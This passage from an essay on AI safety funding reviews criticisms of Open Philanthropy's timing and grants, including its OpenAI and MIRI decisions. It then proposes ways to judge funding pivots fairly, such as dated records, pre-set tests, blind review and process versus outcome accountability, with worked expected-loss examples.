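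Open Philanthropy's later grantmaking gives some idea of what was lost by delaying. It published a detailed call for proposals in early 2025, and its technical safety giving then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). So by then there was plenty of work it was willing to fund. There may have been much less in 2023, when there were fewer trained researchers and models were weaker, leaving less to study. The amount of money is also a poor measure of the good it does. In his 2025 review, Berger said it remained to be seen how the expansion would turn out.

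Berger's letter also gives an example of how much an early grant can achieve. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a programme that began as a side project by some students and trained people for careers in AI safety. Its first cohort had five members. The programme, now called MATS, runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that more than 80% of its former members work full-time in AI safety and security. If the grant had come several years later, the field might now be considerably smaller. But Berger chose this example because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how much the average early grant achieved or how many other small programmes failed.

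Some people complained about delay before they knew how fast AI would progress. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave prizes for essays on AI risk. One reader who commented on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* was upset that the funder seemed to be losing its sense of urgency just as the problem had become most urgent. Another got the same impression but assumed that the judges had mainly wanted to reward good, original arguments. The first reader was relying on appearances, but the complaint was not based on hindsight about the progress of 2025 and 2026.

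Berger's views have changed since then. In March 2026 he wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He had begun each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow down, and it hadn't. He also warned that people create bubbles by expecting recent growth to continue. In the same letter he wrote that giving on AI might not rise dramatically in 2026. A few months later, the organisation was on course to spend almost three times as much as in 2025.

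That September, Berger said in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the early bets on AI had "aged really well". He has an interest in saying so, because Coefficient Giving hopes to advise employees of AI companies who are about to become rich. Admitting that it once spent too slowly does his organisation little harm with these donors, since the admission is also an argument for giving more now.

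Karnofsky's forecast has ten years left to run. If AI progress stalls, people may later judge the spending of 2026 to be a premature pivot and Berger's regret about 2024 to be a mistake.

### The OpenAI grant and the money MIRI did not get

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Critics have condemned Open Philanthropy both for an action, giving so much to OpenAI, and for an omission, giving so little to MIRI.

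OpenAI was a non-profit research group when it received the grant. Five years later it released ChatGPT. In *What just happened?* (2026), a series of posts on the history of the field, former OpenAI employee Richard Ngo considers the release one of the events that did most to speed up AI.

Open Philanthropy wanted influence in return for its grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky got a seat on the board. One defender of the grant thinks it was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy ever made, because the seat made it easier to push OpenAI towards safety. In this defender's view, the grant cost little money, and the main risk was that outsiders would take it as an endorsement.

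In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Fowler argues that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI needed to do $30 million worth of good to break even. He estimates that the money could have supported a group the size of MIRI for about ten years based on MIRI's 2017 finances, or about four based on its 2020 finances. A critic complained that the post left out the grant's purpose and that readers would conclude OpenAI had been obviously bad from the start. Fowler replied that Open Philanthropy's own 1,700-word justification was central to his argument.

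Judging the grant requires knowing what OpenAI would have done without it. Donors had pledged a billion dollars, so $30 million looked like about 3% of OpenAI's funding. But according to a later news report, donors gave only $133 million, which makes Open Philanthropy's share more than a fifth. Open Philanthropy could not have been sure in 2017 that most of the pledges would never arrive, so a reviewer who blames it for providing a fifth of the money is relying on hindsight. Ngo thinks such calculations are no excuse. If two groups both contribute to something harmful, he holds both responsible, even if it would have happened without either one.

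A reviewer who didn't know how OpenAI turned out could also criticise how Open Philanthropy made the decision. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that two OpenAI researchers were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. These ties were a good reason to ask someone independent to check the grant, though they don't prove it was a bad idea.

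MIRI's supporters make the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy was too cautious. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that its staff had considered between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and chose the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. Around the same time, Open Philanthropy gave about ten times as much to a new university centre. Ngo argues that Karnofsky ignored MIRI's warnings for eight years because MIRI lacked prestigious supporters, then made nearly the same mistake by giving most of the money to prestigious institutions. He thinks MIRI's early warnings were strong evidence that it understood the problem.

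They were evidence that MIRI was good at predicting danger, but not necessarily that it could reduce it. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, the former journalist's essay about changing his mind on AI, could not name a particular AI safety breakthrough by either MIRI, after 25 years, or Redwood Research, after five. The commenter was criticizing their results rather than their timing, and as an outsider might have missed important work. MIRI's supporters can also answer that it might have achieved more with more money.

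Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks that giving MIRI more money could have been dangerous. MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team that might have included only one philosopher. Dai argued in reply to Ngo that if Open Philanthropy had funded MIRI generously in 2016, it would have been funding that plan.

Ngo asked what evidence there was that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Wei Dai cited MIRI's statements from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction that he could remember, and a former employee's account of a later attempt to recruit people to build AI. Ngo also thinks the plan would have failed harmlessly, because its first step was to solve some theoretical problems. Open Philanthropy's omission either held back valuable theory or prevented a reckless project, depending on whom one believes.

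MIRI's loss is easy to see because MIRI knows what it received and has well-known supporters who have been complaining for years. Evaluators could take full account of that loss and still overlook people who never knew they might have received a grant.

### Haste, delay or the wrong direction

Ngo's main criticism of the field is that people who set out to make AI safer ended up making it more powerful. One of his examples is a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce more of the kind they like. Safety researchers at OpenAI developed it for language models. Some of them also worked on a system that could search the web, arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest. This system was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

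Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the training method, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. Ngo doubts this. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a small model that learned from human ratings to those of a model more than 100 times as large that learned only from example answers. This is good evidence that the method made models more pleasant to use, but it doesn't show how long OpenAI or a competitor would have taken to release a popular chatbot without it.

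Researchers also defended faster progress by arguing that early, gradual progress would be safer. If AI research slows down while computers keep improving, someone may later build a powerful system on all the unused hardware, and AI may advance suddenly and dangerously. Ngo objects that people can use this argument to justify speeding up almost anything, by assuming that some other shortage will limit progress later. Different people assumed different shortages, and together they found reasons to speed up nearly everything. He adds that no event could prove the argument wrong, because its supporters can always imagine a history that would have been worse. As with the year 2000 repairs, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise, and this can protect people who acted from blame as well as people who waited.

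Ngo argues that people who achieve the opposite of what they set out to do, and are never held to account, should not be trusted with more power. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He now works on the kind of theory he thinks Open Philanthropy underfunded, and says this could make him biased. But he was fairly dismissive of the same research during his first five years in the field, so he didn't reach this view simply by defending his own work.

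*Have we already lost?* (2026) reviews a more recent strategy, the plan that its author believes the AI safety community was following in 2024. The plan had three steps:

1. Gain time, mainly by getting AI companies to promise that they would stop or add safeguards if their models became dangerous.
2. Build AI that could do useful research, and find ways to control it that would work at least for a while.
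3. Use this AI to solve the remaining technical and political problems.

People gave the third step the least attention, and many hoped to improvise when they reached it. The plan also assumed that nobody could stop AI development in the near future.

Looking back, the author gives five reasons for thinking the situation has worsened. Many policy plans failed, AI progressed faster than expected, the community staked too much on Anthropic and lost its independence, some ambitious research didn't succeed, and politics became less favourable. Only the second is directly about timing, though the other problems might have mattered less with more time. The author still thinks the answer to the title's question is no, partly because simple methods of controlling AI have worked better than expected. One reader commented that this had been the plan of one group of researchers, not of the whole field.

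It's easier to regret a strategy than to say what people should have done instead. In a reply to Ngo, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* considers whether safety advocates could have pushed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into a joint promise to pause at the same level of danger. There are two reasons to doubt that this would have worked. By the post's count, safety advocates had won only two of six political battles at OpenAI. The three companies were also not far enough ahead of the others. In July 2024, a Meta model that anybody could download scored only one point below Anthropic's best model on an index that combines many tests. A year later, Elon Musk's xAI had almost caught up with OpenAI. The promise would have needed to include Meta and xAI, or make an exception for when they came close.

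If that is right, some critics are comparing what people did with an option they never had. But people could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any failure, because they seldom know how much difference they can make until they try.

The table sorts these reviews by the main mistake each describes. It leaves out the complaint that MIRI and Redwood have produced no breakthrough, because they could have failed to produce one whatever their timing.

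| Reviewer | Main complaint | Type of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Open Philanthropy's long timelines controlled its funding | Delay |
| Berger | Technical grants and security hiring grew too slowly | Delay |
| A reader of the 2023 contest results | Open Philanthropy seemed to be losing its sense of urgency | Delay |
| Ngo | Safety researchers helped to speed up AI | Wrong direction |
| Fowler | Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million | Wrong direction |
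| Wei Dai | MIRI planned to build a self-improving AI itself | Wrong direction |
| *Have we already lost?* | The community relied on weak promises and on one company | Wrong direction |

Three of the seven mainly complain about delay, four about action in the wrong direction, and none about acting too early. The categories overlap, since Ngo also thinks Open Philanthropy neglected MIRI, and Yudkowsky thinks some of its grants did harm.

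Premature action comes up only in passing. Berger wonders whether safety advocates overstepped and provoked some of the opposition to AI regulation. He notes that the first version of a proposed Californian law seems to have mobilised several influential opponents. The commenter who compared Yudkowsky with Cotra expects some well-known forecasts of AI by 2027 to prove much too early, and thinks Cotra will then deserve credit for pushing the other way.

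These seven critics complain about lateness far more than we would expect if people overlook late pivots. They are only limited evidence against that idea, because they are outspoken, nearly all insiders, and not representative of everyone who judges AI safety strategy. Someone who decided in 2018 that the whole field was premature probably took another job and never wrote a retrospective. Several of the critics also have a stake in the argument, and at least five were writing in 2025 or 2026, when rapid progress made earlier caution look worse. Critics writing during a long quiet period might have complained mainly about wasted money and failed predictions.

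Insiders can also see more of the harm done by a late pivot. They know which proposals Open Philanthropy turned down, which researchers left the field, and how long a grant took to arrive. A journalist or an ordinary donor knows little of this and so might judge a late pivot too leniently, even if people in the field do not.

The number of complaints also depends on the number of mistakes. If Open Philanthropy often moved too late and never too early, fair judges would complain only about delay. Testing whether judges are too lenient would require comparing the blame for each mistake with the harm it did. Yudkowsky calls Open Philanthropy irredeemably broken, which is a harsh judgment. Berger calls its spending in 2024 too slow, but nobody knows what faster spending would have achieved, so it is hard to say whether his criticism is too mild.

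## Ways to judge the timing of a pivot more fairly

Open Philanthropy's critics had to argue from published forecasts, old posts and memories of private conversations. A funder can leave its reviewers much better evidence, but only if it starts collecting that evidence before anyone knows how the decision will turn out.

### A dated record

When the invented funder decides whether to pivot, someone can write a page or two recording the date, the funder's estimate of the probability of powerful AI within three years, and the evidence for that estimate. The record should also explain what the funder means by "powerful", how much harm it expects from pivoting too early or too late, and which options it rejected. Like the minutes in the earlier example, this record helps prevent hindsight bias but not outcome bias.

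The rejected options are worth recording because people often consider too few. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) recommends making a long list of options before evaluating any. It also suggests that organisations require teams to document several potential risks before choosing which to work on. The advice takes little effort to follow, but it comes from general research on decision-making, and the paper did not test it on AI organisations.

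A director who wants to pivot and knows the threshold is 10% can write 12% in the memo. To make this harder, each member of staff could write down an estimate before the director gives an opinion, and send a copy to someone outside the organisation. The funder could also record many smaller forecasts, such as whether a new model will pass a particular test by June. Nobody can check a single estimate of 15%, but if a third of the events the funder puts at 15% happen, its estimates are too low.

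### Tests fixed in advance

People whose forecasts fail can usually find a reason to go on believing them. A funder can make this harder by writing down what it expects to happen by a certain date and what it will do if that doesn't happen.

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from mid-2025, proposes a test for everyone who worries about AI risk. If the situation in January 2028 feels "basically like it does today", the author thinks they should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. The post compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell shares if the price falls to a set level.

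The author thinks the danger is real, but suspects that emotional distress makes it seem more urgent than it is. If so, people in 2028 will admit that their timelines were slightly too short and then insist that powerful AI is about to arrive. Some may argue that *AI 2027* didn't come true because so many people read it and acted on it. The author wants people to decide now how they would tell whether this is true.

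Many readers of *Consider chilling out in 2028* disliked the date. One said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought powerful AI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, and that the proposal made no sense on about 80% of the predictions people had registered. The author replied that they hadn't known this. Another reader thought that working flat out now and relaxing in 2028 was backwards, because people should save their greatest efforts for when powerful AI is close. A third pointed out that AI built without proper understanding would be dangerous whenever it arrived. If little has happened by 2028, that would therefore be a reason to change the timing of the work, but a poor reason to abandon it.

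The wording is a bigger problem than the date. The author admitted not knowing how to define "basically like it does today" and asked readers for suggestions. In 2028, someone who expects powerful AI in 2031 will feel that only a few years are left, while a sceptic will feel that nothing has happened, and both can claim the test supports them.

A better test would rely on something anyone can observe. One commenter suggested watching whether companies are willing to start building five-gigawatt training systems in 2027 or 2028, and whether their revenues keep growing before then. Another expected growth in computing power to slow substantially by around 2030, and so thought 2032 or 2034 was a more reasonable date for reconsidering. That commenter saw little value in a shared date, though.

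A funder can cheat by choosing a test it is sure to pass, or by setting ten tests and reporting only the favorable results. It can also change the test, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, before any model had triggered that pledge. Changing a test is sometimes right because conditions change. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) describes two errors people make in changing conditions: sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. A funder that changes its test should publish the old version, the new one and its reasons.

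A rule can help reviewers even when it is broken. OpenAI had set a 30-minute limit for explaining serious alerts, so outsiders could see that the company was too slow to stop its training run in September.

### A log of declined pivots

A funder that keeps its old plan may have no record of the pivots it could have made. It can log every proposal to pivot that it turns down or puts off, with the date, its probability estimate, its reasons, and when it will reconsider. If nobody proposes a pivot, it can still record every three months that it considered one and decided against it.

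The log makes a late pivot easier to trace. It may also weaken omission bias, because it turns inaction into a decision that somebody made, though nobody seems to have tested that effect with funders. The log is more useful if staff return to it a year later and note what happened to the projects that found money elsewhere, since those projects give some idea of what the funder missed.

Staff can keep the log short by discouraging people from making proposals, or hide an important refusal among dozens of trivial ones. A critic can also treat the funder unfairly by quoting the one warning that came true and ignoring the rest. A reviewer should therefore read all the entries, or a random sample. If a funder declined 40 pivots and each time estimated a 5% chance that the threat was real, about two of the threats should turn out to be real. If ten do, the funder was probably underestimating the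 danger, unless all ten warnings were about the same event.

### Reviewers who don't know the result

In the flood experiment, warning people about hindsight had no detectable effect on their verdicts, so it seems safer to withhold the result from reviewers until they have read the file and recorded a grade for the decision. After learning the result, they could change the grade only if they explained in writing what the result had revealed about the decision. This would prevent hindsight bias and outcome bias in the first grade, while still letting reviewers use the result as evidence.

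A funder can easily hide the result of a small grant from reviewers by removing names and the final report. But everyone will know whether powerful AI has arrived, so blind reviewers would have to grade a pivot soon after the funder makes it. They will probably share some of the funder's mistaken assumptions, because they are living through the same period. A panel ten years later may see those mistakes more clearly, but will find it harder to tell which were avoidable.

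The argument for blind review is mostly logical, because a result can't bias people who don't know it. A funder could measure how much difference blinding makes by giving the same files on old grants to two groups of reviewers and telling only one group how the grants turned out. The main weakness of blind review is that the funder might leave embarrassing emails out of the file or choose friendly reviewers, so somebody independent should choose both the documents and the reviewers.

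### A range for the cost of delay

Reviewers who don't know the outcome can still overlook harm that nobody sees, so the file they review should include an estimate of the harm delay would cause. A range is better than a single figure, which would look more precise than it is.

Suppose the invented funder thinks a late pivot would be between 3 and 20 times as harmful as a premature one. Its threshold for pivoting is then between about 5% and 25%. If it puts the probability of powerful AI at 15%, which is within that range, the decision depends on how much worse being late is. Pivoting is the better bet if being late is more than 5.7 times as bad as being early (0.85 divided by 0.15). Staff can discuss whether there are enough good short-term projects to make that plausible.

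Someone who wants to avoid criticism can give a range so wide that it would justify any decision. Before deciding, the funder could ask one supporter and one opponent of the pivot to each give a range, with reasons. Both should also estimate what the theoretical research would lose, because that loss is just as hard to see. After a late pivot, a reviewer can compare the estimates with what the funder eventually found to support. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals made such a comparison possible.

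### Answering for the process or the result

Most of these remedies rely on *process accountability*, or having to answer for how one reached a decision, rather than *outcome accountability*, or having to answer for the result. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the large body of research on how accountability affects judgment and choice. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite that review and later experiments as generally favouring process accountability. In some of the experiments, people who had to explain their decision process put less money into losing projects and gave more realistic probabilities.

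Tetlock told Beck that a specific kind of accountability improves judgement, "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience", in which people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, but don't know what their audience wants to hear.

Patil and colleagues think this explains why process accountability looked so good in the laboratory. Participants usually didn't know which procedures the experimenters would approve of, so they had to think carefully. People in a real organisation often do know, and they can defend themselves by saying they followed the approved procedure, even if it works badly.

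Process accountability can produce defensive paperwork. For example, a director might make a decision and then have staff write a memo listing rejected options that nobody wanted. Sceptics call this "cosmetic compliance". Reviewers might get franker answers by changing the tone of their questions. Patil and colleagues contrast demanding that people justify their views with asking them to help others understand those views, though they think researchers still have much to learn about the effects of such changes.

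The benefits of process accountability may also be smaller for hard decisions. In three studies, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that it improved judgement on fairly simple tasks but not on more complex ones. A pivot is surely complex, since the importance of one piece of news about AI often depends on several others.

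The largest test comes from a forecasting competition sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied 1,850 people who spent ten months forecasting the answers to up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone received the same training, but people were randomly assigned to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or both. The researchers averaged the forecasts in each group and measured the error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. For example, a forecast of 75% for an event that happens scores 0.125.

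| What forecasters answered for | Error of the group's average forecast | How often their comments led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |

Forecasters held accountable for accuracy did best, and their lead grew over time. The gap was smaller and less certain for individual forecasters than for the group averages. In a separate comparison, people accountable to nobody scored 0.411 and a group held accountable for accuracy scored 0.282, but Chang and colleagues concede that the groups were not well matched.

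Process accountability did help people share what they knew. Forecasters who were held accountable for their process wrote the most persuasive comments, and readers who changed a forecast after reading a comment became more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group the writer belonged to.

In all three groups, people who reported using the recommended methods were more accurate. Yet the group judged only on process, which had the strongest incentive to use those methods, was the least accurate. Perhaps some people reported using the methods without using them well, or perhaps the people who chose to use them were already better forecasters. Half of each process score came from counting things such as forecasts, links and clicks on news stories. Chang and colleagues did not tell forecasters exactly what they were counting, which made the scores harder to game. A funder's staff will usually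 know what their reviewers look for, so they could game such scores more easily.

These results don't show that reviewers should judge a pivot by how it turned out. The forecasters got frequent, clear answers, so luck mostly evened out, but a funder may pivot only once or twice. Chang and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings hold where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback. It would make sense to hold the funder's staff accountable for the accuracy of their many small forecasts and for how they decided whether to pivot.

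In the experiment, people who had to answer for both achieved most of the accuracy and most of the persuasiveness. But Patil and colleagues warn that mixed systems often go wrong, because people concentrate on one goal and neglect the other, or analyse the problem for so long that they never decide. Such indecision is a serious danger for a funder already worried about being late.

Reviewers should also agree on their standard in advance, because people tend to choose one that suits their opinion of whoever they are judging. Patil and colleagues describe a study of American managers in which conservatives were more likely to want strict outcome accountability for public school teachers, while liberals were more likely to want it for companies' personnel managers. A funder's admirers may likewise judge it only on how carefully it thought, and its critics only on what it achieved.

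### One funder or several

A pivot may be late without any individual having made a mistake. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) show that how an organisation arranges its decisions affects which errors it makes. Suppose each reviewer approves a good project with probability 0.8. If two reviewers judge independently and both must approve, a good project passes 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If one approval is enough, the project fails only when both refuse, so it passes 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96% of the time.

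Bad projects also pass more often when one approval is enough. If two reviewers independently approve a bad project with probability 0.3 each, it passes 9% of the time when both must agree and 51% when either can approve it alone. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extend the analysis to committees and ask how many members should have to agree and whether extra reviews are worth their cost.

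The table applies these invented probabilities to a hundred proposed pivots, of which twenty are needed and eighty are not.

| Who must approve | Needed pivots approved (of 20) | Needless pivots approved (of 80) | Loss if late is nine times as bad | Loss if both are equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two reviewers | 12.8 | 7.2 | 72 | 14 |
| A single reviewer | 16 | 24 | 60 | 28 |
| Either of two reviewers | 19.2 | 40.8 | 48 | 42 |
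| Any two of three reviewers | 17.9 | 17.3 | 36 | 19 |

Requiring two signatures is the best arrangement in the table if late and premature pivots are equally bad, but the worst if late pivots are much worse. A committee of three that decides by majority does better than a single reviewer in both cases, but a third review takes staff time and may delay the decision.

In a field with one large funder, a pivot may need approval from a programme officer, the chief executive and the board. With the same probabilities, each of them would approve 80% of good pivots, but only 51% would get through all three. A critic who blames whoever refused last overlooks the effect of requiring three approvals. In a field with three independent funders, an applicant needs only one to agree, so 99% of good projects would get funded. About 66% of bad projects would also get funded, which is a serious drawback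 if the projects could do harm.

These figures assume that reviewers make independent mistakes. If three funders read the same forecasts and follow each other's lead, they act more like one funder than three. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* pointed out that this can cause problems even if the shared forecast is correct. If everyone agrees that AI will probably arrive within ten years, and each funder pays only for the projects at the top of its list, research that would help in thirty years gets no money. A reviewer should therefore ask what other funders were doing. A funder may have been right to keep some theoretical research going if everyone else had dropped it.

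### Reviewing a pivot at 15%

Suppose the hypothetical funder saw a 15% chance of powerful AI within three years, judged a late pivot nine times as harmful as a premature one, and moved its money. Three years later, powerful AI has not arrived, the theoretical programme has closed, and a journalist has found several of its angry former researchers.

A reviewer would need a file that answers at least these questions.

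| Question | What the file should contain | What would count against the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Was 15% a reasonable estimate? | Each person's estimate and evidence, dated before the meeting | Estimates that rose only after the director announced the plan |
| Was being late really so much worse? | Ranges for both kinds of harm, including one from an opponent of the pivot | No estimate of what the theoretical research would have achieved |
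| Would a smaller step have been enough? | The rejected options, with reasons | Nobody considered moving only part of the money |
| Did the funder treat people fairly? | Contracts, notice periods and promises to grantees | It broke contracts when it had enough uncommitted money |
| When would it reconsider? | A date and an observable test | The date passed and nobody looked |

If the reviewer finds the file sound, they should approve of the decision. On the staff's figures, the expected loss was 0.85 units from pivoting and 1.35 from staying. The actual loss from pivoting was a full unit, but the staff had given that outcome an 85% chance. Someone who had put equal trust in the staff and in a sceptic who gave it a 98% chance should now trust the staff only slightly less, at 46% instead of 50%.

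The reviewer should judge what the staff did after the pivot separately from the pivot itself. If the staff spread their 15% evenly over the three years, then after two years without powerful AI, the chance of it arriving in the third year was about 5.6% (5 divided by 90). Without new evidence, they had good reason by then to consider putting uncommitted money back into theory. If they never looked at the question again, they made a mistake in the third year, even though they had been right to pivot in the first.

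A weak file could reverse the verdict. Suppose the opponent of the pivot had argued that the funder could find only a few good short-term projects, so being late would be only three times as bad as being early. The threshold would then have been 25%. If the director ignored this argument and nobody can say why, the reviewer has good grounds for criticism, and would have had the same grounds if powerful AI had arrived in the second year.

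### Reviewing a funder that waited at 15%

A second funder made the same estimates in the same month and kept its old plan. Powerful AI did not arrive, the funder's researchers are still publishing, and nobody has asked for a review. A fair reviewer would ask this funder the same questions, starting with why it kept its plan when its own estimates supported a pivot.

If it had no answer, it made the wrong decision and was lucky. Staying had an expected loss of 1.35 units, half a unit more than pivoting. That is a moderate mistake, and the reviewer should criticise it exactly as firmly as they would if powerful AI had arrived.

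However, the funder's staff may have had little experience of short-term projects, so that a late pivot would have lost only 3 units. In that case, staying had an expected loss of 0.45 units and was clearly right.

Or perhaps the organization was waiting for an important report due in three months. Suppose the staff thought there was a 40% chance the report would raise their probability of powerful AI to 30%, and a 60% chance it would lower that probability to 5%. They planned to pivot only if the probability rose. As in the earlier example, each month of delay loses a quarter of a unit if powerful AI is coming.

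| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pivot at once | 0.85 |
| Wait three months for the report, then decide | 0.64 |
| Keep the old plan whatever happens | 1.35 |

On these figures, waiting for the report was better than pivoting at once. But if the report had been due in a year, waiting would have had an expected loss of about 0.91, and the funder should have pivoted at once.

To get credit for this answer, the funder must have logged at the time which report it was waiting for, when the report was due, and which findings would lead to a pivot. The funder could then be faulted for doing nothing after the report raised the probability to 30%, or for continuing to wait month after month when the report was late.

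The second funder may have no record of why it kept its plan, because keeping a plan requires much less paperwork than changing one. A reviewer then can't tell whether the funder had a good reason to wait or never considered changing course. If the first funder had closed a research programme without recording why, the reviewer would have counted that heavily against it, and should treat the second funder's missing record the same way.
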